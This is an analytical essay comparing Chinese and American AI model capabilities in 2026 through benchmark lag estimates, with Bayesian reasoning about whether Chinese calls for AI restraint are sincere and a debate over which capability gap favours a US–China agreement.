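Other researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses Epoch's index and the length of the tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match earlier closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so these comparisons are a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

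| Source | Period | How far Chinese or open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | 39 Arena points, or 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI, on Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, on open-weight models | From January 2026 | 4 months and 8 index points on average |
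| Mozilla | September 2026 | 5 points on Epoch's index; about 4.4 months by task length |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

McGuire's eight months is the same as CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 2.7 percent gap that journalists often quote from Stanford means very little, because Arena scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. The gap in points, 39, is more useful. On Arena's chess-style scale, it implies that voters would prefer the top American model (Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points) to the top Chinese one (Dola-Seed 2.0, with 1,464) about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, so voters would have preferred GPT-4 about 85 percent of the time. Euronews mistook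 GPT-4's score for the gap and reported that the American lead had once been more than 1,300 points.

Arena voters reward answers they like, which may have little to do with how well a model does hard technical work. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can tune their models to do well on the site. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking in July 2026. But K3 did much worse than the latest frontier models when British and American government testers tried it on hacking tasks that month (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

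Companies can also make a model look better by choosing the tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one of CAISI's private tests, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90 and 96 percent. Developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not, and on an easy test the better model can't score much higher. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

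Older tests can miss a new American advance. DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite score from the research firm SemiAnalysis. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models, and tests from GPT-4o's time probably captured little of their advantage.

A gap in points doesn't convert directly into months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should equal about seven months, but the measured lag is four months. The lag is measured from the date when a closed model first reached a given score, and a single release can raise the frontier by several points.

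The gap also changes quickly. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to cut the open-weight gap on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). By early December the model was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models probably explain much of the change, though the firm may also have revised its index. Raschka's figure of 93 days can still be right, because it measures how long K3.1 Pro took to match an older score, not how far it is from the newest models.

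China is much further behind in computing power. McGuire estimates that China will produce 2 percent as much as American firms have, or a ratio of 50 to 1. The study that Anthropic cites puts the ratio at 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls. The ratios differ partly because McGuire counts what China can make, while the study counts what each country's AI sector can use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

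A follower can also manage with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150.

Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead, because companies use some models internally before they sell them. Suppose American companies typically keep a new model to themselves for four months and Chinese companies for one. A public gap of eight months would then mean a real gap of eleven. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, on building software exploits. It scored 57 percent, against 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. But Chinese companies hold models back too. Anthropic thinks they are moving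 away from open releases, in which case comparisons of open-weight models may leave out China's best work.

As of late 2026, China's best public models are probably four to eight months behind the best public American models on demanding tasks, and somewhat further behind the best models American companies have not released. That is close enough for China to hope to catch up.

### What a call for restraint can reveal

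A statement can be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, as long as sincere speakers are more likely to make it than insincere ones. Actions that require a sacrifice are usually more informative, provided an insincere government would lose more by them than a sincere one. For example, if China let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, it would lose some secrecy even if it meant to obey a limit, and it would probably also get caught if it meant to cheat.

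The odds on an explanation after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here China is "strategic" if it asks for restraint only because a slower leader would help it, and "sincere" if it fears AI. Suppose a strategic government would admit inspectors 3 percent of the time and a sincere one 30 percent. If China admitted inspectors, the ratio would be 1 to 10, and someone who started at even odds should lower the probability that it was strategic from 50 percent to 9 percent. If China refused, the ratio would be 97 to 70, and the probability would rise only to 58 percent, because most sincere governments would refuse too.

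The size of the gap changes how much China would give up under the restraint it calls for. In 2023, a halt at GPT-4's level would not have stopped any Chinese project for about a year, but a halt between two equally advanced countries would stop both immediately.

The table shows how much this could matter. It starts from even odds and allows only the two explanations. The probabilities of a call are invented.

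| China's position | Chance of a call if strategic | Chance of a call if sincere | Probability of "strategic" after a call | Probability of "strategic" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Near parity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% | 75% |
| Ahead | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12.5% | 75% |

At near parity, for example, the chance that China is strategic and calls for restraint is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The chance that it is sincere and calls for restraint is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If China calls for restraint, the chance that it is strategic is therefore 0.2 / 0.6, or one third.

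The numbers are based on the assumption that a strategic China would become less interested in restraint as it caught up, because a limit would hold back its own labs too. If it led, it would call for restraint only occasionally, perhaps to look responsible. A sincere China would also become slightly less likely to call for restraint once it had a lead to protect.

When China is far behind, a call for restraint is almost worthless as evidence, because a sincere government and a strategic one would both probably make it. Silence would be more informative, since a strategic government would lose nothing by calling for restraint. When China is closer to parity, a call is evidence that the government is sincere, and silence is evidence that it isn't.

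A call for restraint and silence can't both be evidence that China is strategic, so an analyst who becomes more suspicious whatever China does has made a mistake. At near parity, the chance of a call is 60 percent and the chance of silence is 40 percent. A call lowers the probability that China is strategic to 33 percent, and silence raises it to 75 percent. The weighted average is (0.6 × 33%) + (0.4 × 75%), which is the original 50 percent.

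The starting odds make a large difference. Someone who was 80 percent sure that China was strategic would end up at 82 percent after a call for restraint if China was far behind, 67 percent if it was near parity and 36 percent if it led. Someone who started at 20 percent would end up at 22, 11 and 3 percent in the same three cases. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether China is strategic, because they started with different odds.

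The near-parity result also depends heavily on the assumed 0.4 chance that a strategic China would call for restraint. If that chance were 0.7, a call would lower the probability that China is acting strategically only to 47 percent. If the chances were 0.9 for a strategic China and 0.6 for a sincere one, a call would raise that probability to 60 percent.

The model of Roussel and colleagues gives a reason to choose a number above 0.4. In their example, a country that keeps racing while its rival pauses gains 0.36 if it trails by 0.1, 0.30 if the two are level, and 0.18 if it leads by 0.1. A government that plans to cheat therefore wants its rival to pause at any of these gaps, and its motive is only slightly weaker at parity than when it trails.

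So the 0.4 is reasonable only for a call that would bind the caller. If a nearly level China asked for inspected limits on both countries, that would be good evidence of sincerity, but a request that only American labs stop would not be. China has mainly asked for testing and human control, which would require little of either kind of government, so the ratio should be close to 1 whatever the gap.

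China's position in late 2026 is somewhere between the first two rows. If a strategic China would call for restraint with probability 0.65 and a sincere China with probability 0.8, a call lowers the probability that China is strategic from 50 percent to 45, which is too small a change to settle an argument.

A foreign ministry repeats its talking points, so a dozen speeches based on one policy are little more evidence than one speech. Twelve calls from a China that was far behind, each with a ratio of 9 to 8, would raise the probability from 50 percent to 80 if they were independent.

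The example also leaves out other explanations for Chinese diplomacy, so evidence against a trailing-power motive is not necessarily evidence that China fears AI. Suppose a government that wanted standing and customers abroad would call for restraint 90 percent of the time, and all three explanations start out equally likely. At near parity, a call would then lower the probability of "strategic" from 33 percent to 19. The probability of sincere fear would rise only to 38 percent, and that of the search for standing to 43.

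### Chinese calls and the gap from 2023 to 2026

If China calls for restraint only because it is behind, the calls should fade as it catches up. The table lists the main Chinese statements and actions next to the nearest available measure of the gap.

| Date | What China did | The gap at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | Published its Global AI Governance Initiative; signed the Bletchley declaration | More than 300 Arena points in May |
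| February 2025 | Signed the Paris summit statement | 5 Arena points |
| July 2025 | Published its Action Plan; proposed a global AI organisation | Under 2 points on Epoch's index between Alibaba's Qwen3 and xAI's Grok 4 |
| May 2026 | Announced AI talks with Washington | About 8 months, by CAISI's tests |
| July 2026 | Xi warned of loss of control; China launched the new organisation | K3 level with GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena, but well behind the frontier in hacking |
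| September 2026 | Updated its safety framework; rejected Amodei's plan; agreed to an incident channel | 5 points on Epoch's index |
| November 2026 | Xi asked Trump for coordination on safety and human control | About 3 months by Raschka's count, or 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index |

By Arena's measure, China closed most of a very large gap between 2023 and early 2025, and it then said more about AI safety than it had before. Xi made his most explicit statement about loss of control the day after Moonshot released K3. This counts against a simple version of the trailing-power reading, in which the calls would fade as China caught up, and agrees with Xiaomeng Lu's view that Chinese rhetoric became more serious as the models improved.

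But the gap did not shrink steadily. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best US and Chinese models grew from under 2 points in July 2025 to about 7 in December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5. A defender of the trailing-power reading could point out that China's Action Plan, which gave safety only one of its 13 points, came out when the gap was unusually small, and that Xi's stronger warning came a year later, after the gap had widened again. This pattern proves little, because it rests on two texts and AI also became much more dangerous in the year between them. An analyst can still find support for either side by choosing the measure and the dates.

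China also never caught up by the more demanding measures. The smallest gap Epoch AI found was four months, so the prediction that Chinese calls for restraint would fade once China caught up has not really been tested. China rejected Amodei's plan two months after K3 appeared, which could suggest that it was losing interest in restraint, but the plan's terms are enough to explain the rejection.

Besides the growing danger from AI and the wish to reassure foreign customers, several other changes between 2023 and 2026 could have led China to talk more about safety. Chinese companies began building models capable of serious hacking, so a Chinese lab could now cause a disaster too. A US administration that refused to sign the Paris statement replaced one that wanted safety cooperation, which made it easier for Beijing to look responsible by comparison. The United States also tightened its chip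 controls more than once, giving China more to complain about in the same meetings. With so few statements and so many changes, nobody can separate the effect of the gap from that of the other changes.

Researchers would learn more from a narrower comparison of what Chinese officials said in closed meetings just before and after an unexpected change in the gap, such as the one that came with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. If officials who had wanted limits on frontier models lost interest within weeks, growing danger would hardly explain the change.

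### Which gap favours a genuine agreement

McGuire thinks the United States should widen the gap in order to get an agreement. His policy, "maximum pressure", would close the loopholes in the export controls and extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Washington would keep talking to Beijing, but only about safety, not the controls. He rejects loosening the controls to change China's attitude because that would gamble on Chinese goodwill. He also rejects waiting for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change it, since that would risk a disaster.

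The lead McGuire wants is larger than it sounds. He says that AI models, which he calls the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes American models four times as capable, and a 24-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. He expects that Chinese leaders facing such a gap would want to negotiate even modest limits on American AI. He thinks they would have little to bargain with but would comply with an agreement, because better American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

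McGuire is therefore relying on the motive that makes other Americans distrust China. He expects a weak China to seek limits because it wants a stronger rival restrained, and he thinks China would keep its word out of fear. If he is right, a self-interested call for restraint could still lead to a good agreement, and Washington should care more about whether it can enforce the terms than about whether Beijing means well.

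The United States probably could not get that far ahead. The largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months, and the average is seven, even though export controls were in force throughout. 佘 also points out that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Tighter controls might still work better, since McGuire blames loopholes in the existing ones for much of China's progress.

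McGuire also doesn't say which limits the United States would accept on its own models once it was two years ahead. In 1946, American officials who expected a long nuclear monopoly saw less need for a deal.

Anthropic agrees with McGuire that talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. It adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. That is a reason to think a wide gap would be safer even without an agreement.

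After DeepSeek released R1, Goldstein and Salib (2025) took the opposite view in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a LawAI commentary. They argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly race an opponent with all ten miles to go, but two runners who start together should agree to call off the race.

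To illustrate the argument with invented payoffs, suppose dominating the other country is worth 1, being dominated is worth −3 and the status quo is worth 0. At even odds, each country expects −1 from racing, so both should prefer a truce. A country with a 95 percent chance of winning expects 0.8 from racing, so it should refuse a truce. With these numbers, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 75 percent.

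Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese lab to keep the truce. Each country would appoint a chief executive and get an equal share of control and tax revenue. The lab would have to stay at the frontier, so that both countries got the most powerful systems at the same time. Inspectors would only need to confirm that no other lab in either country was ahead of it, which would be easier than monitoring every model. Goldstein and Salib cite the New START nuclear treaty as evidence that rivals can inspect each other, but admit that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

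Roussel and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that racing is most likely near parity. When neither country has a lead, a little corner-cutting can decide the winner, so the temptation to race is strongest.

Their thresholds show that both conclusions can be right, because parity makes a truce easier to keep but harder to start. At exact parity, a mutual pause can hold even if both countries fear a catastrophe less than a laggard would have to at a wider gap. But unless they fear it a great deal, a mutual race can also continue, and which one happens could depend on whether the two countries trust each other.

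The two papers also differ on how much a small lead matters. In their main argument, Goldstein and Salib think a country gains more from each step the further ahead it already is, so the first steps away from a tie matter least. Those steps matter most in Roussel and colleagues' formula, where an extra 0.01 of capability raises a country's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points when the two countries are tied, but by less than half a point when it is 0.3 behind.

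Which assumption is better depends on how the race ends. If the first country to build superintelligence wins everything, a lead of a few weeks could be decisive, and Roussel and colleagues are right. If AI adds to economic and military power gradually, a few weeks should hardly matter, and Goldstein and Salib are right. Chinese writers who care mainly about spreading AI through the economy seem closer to the gradual view, while Amodei and Trump talk as though the race will have a winner.

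McGuire differs from both papers on punishment. Roussel and colleagues include no penalty for cheating, so in their model a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to keep to a pause. McGuire assumes that a dominant United States could catch and punish cheating, which would reverse that result if the penalty were large enough. He also assumes that a China falling far behind would negotiate rather than gamble on a reckless project of its own or a move against Taiwan. This second assumption is the weakest part of his case, because he offers no evidence about how Chinese leaders would behave under that much pressure.

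Cold War history offers some support to each side. McGuire cites the hotline and the partial test ban, which Washington and Moscow agreed to in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States had far more nuclear weapons at the time, though McGuire attributes the agreements to the crisis rather than to the American lead. These agreements hardly affected the balance of power. The two countries did not limit the long-range missiles that decided that balance until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If AI diplomacy followed the same pattern, the United States and China could agree on an incident channel or a ban on a few dangerous uses while one was well ahead, but limits on frontier models might have to wait until the two were nearly level.
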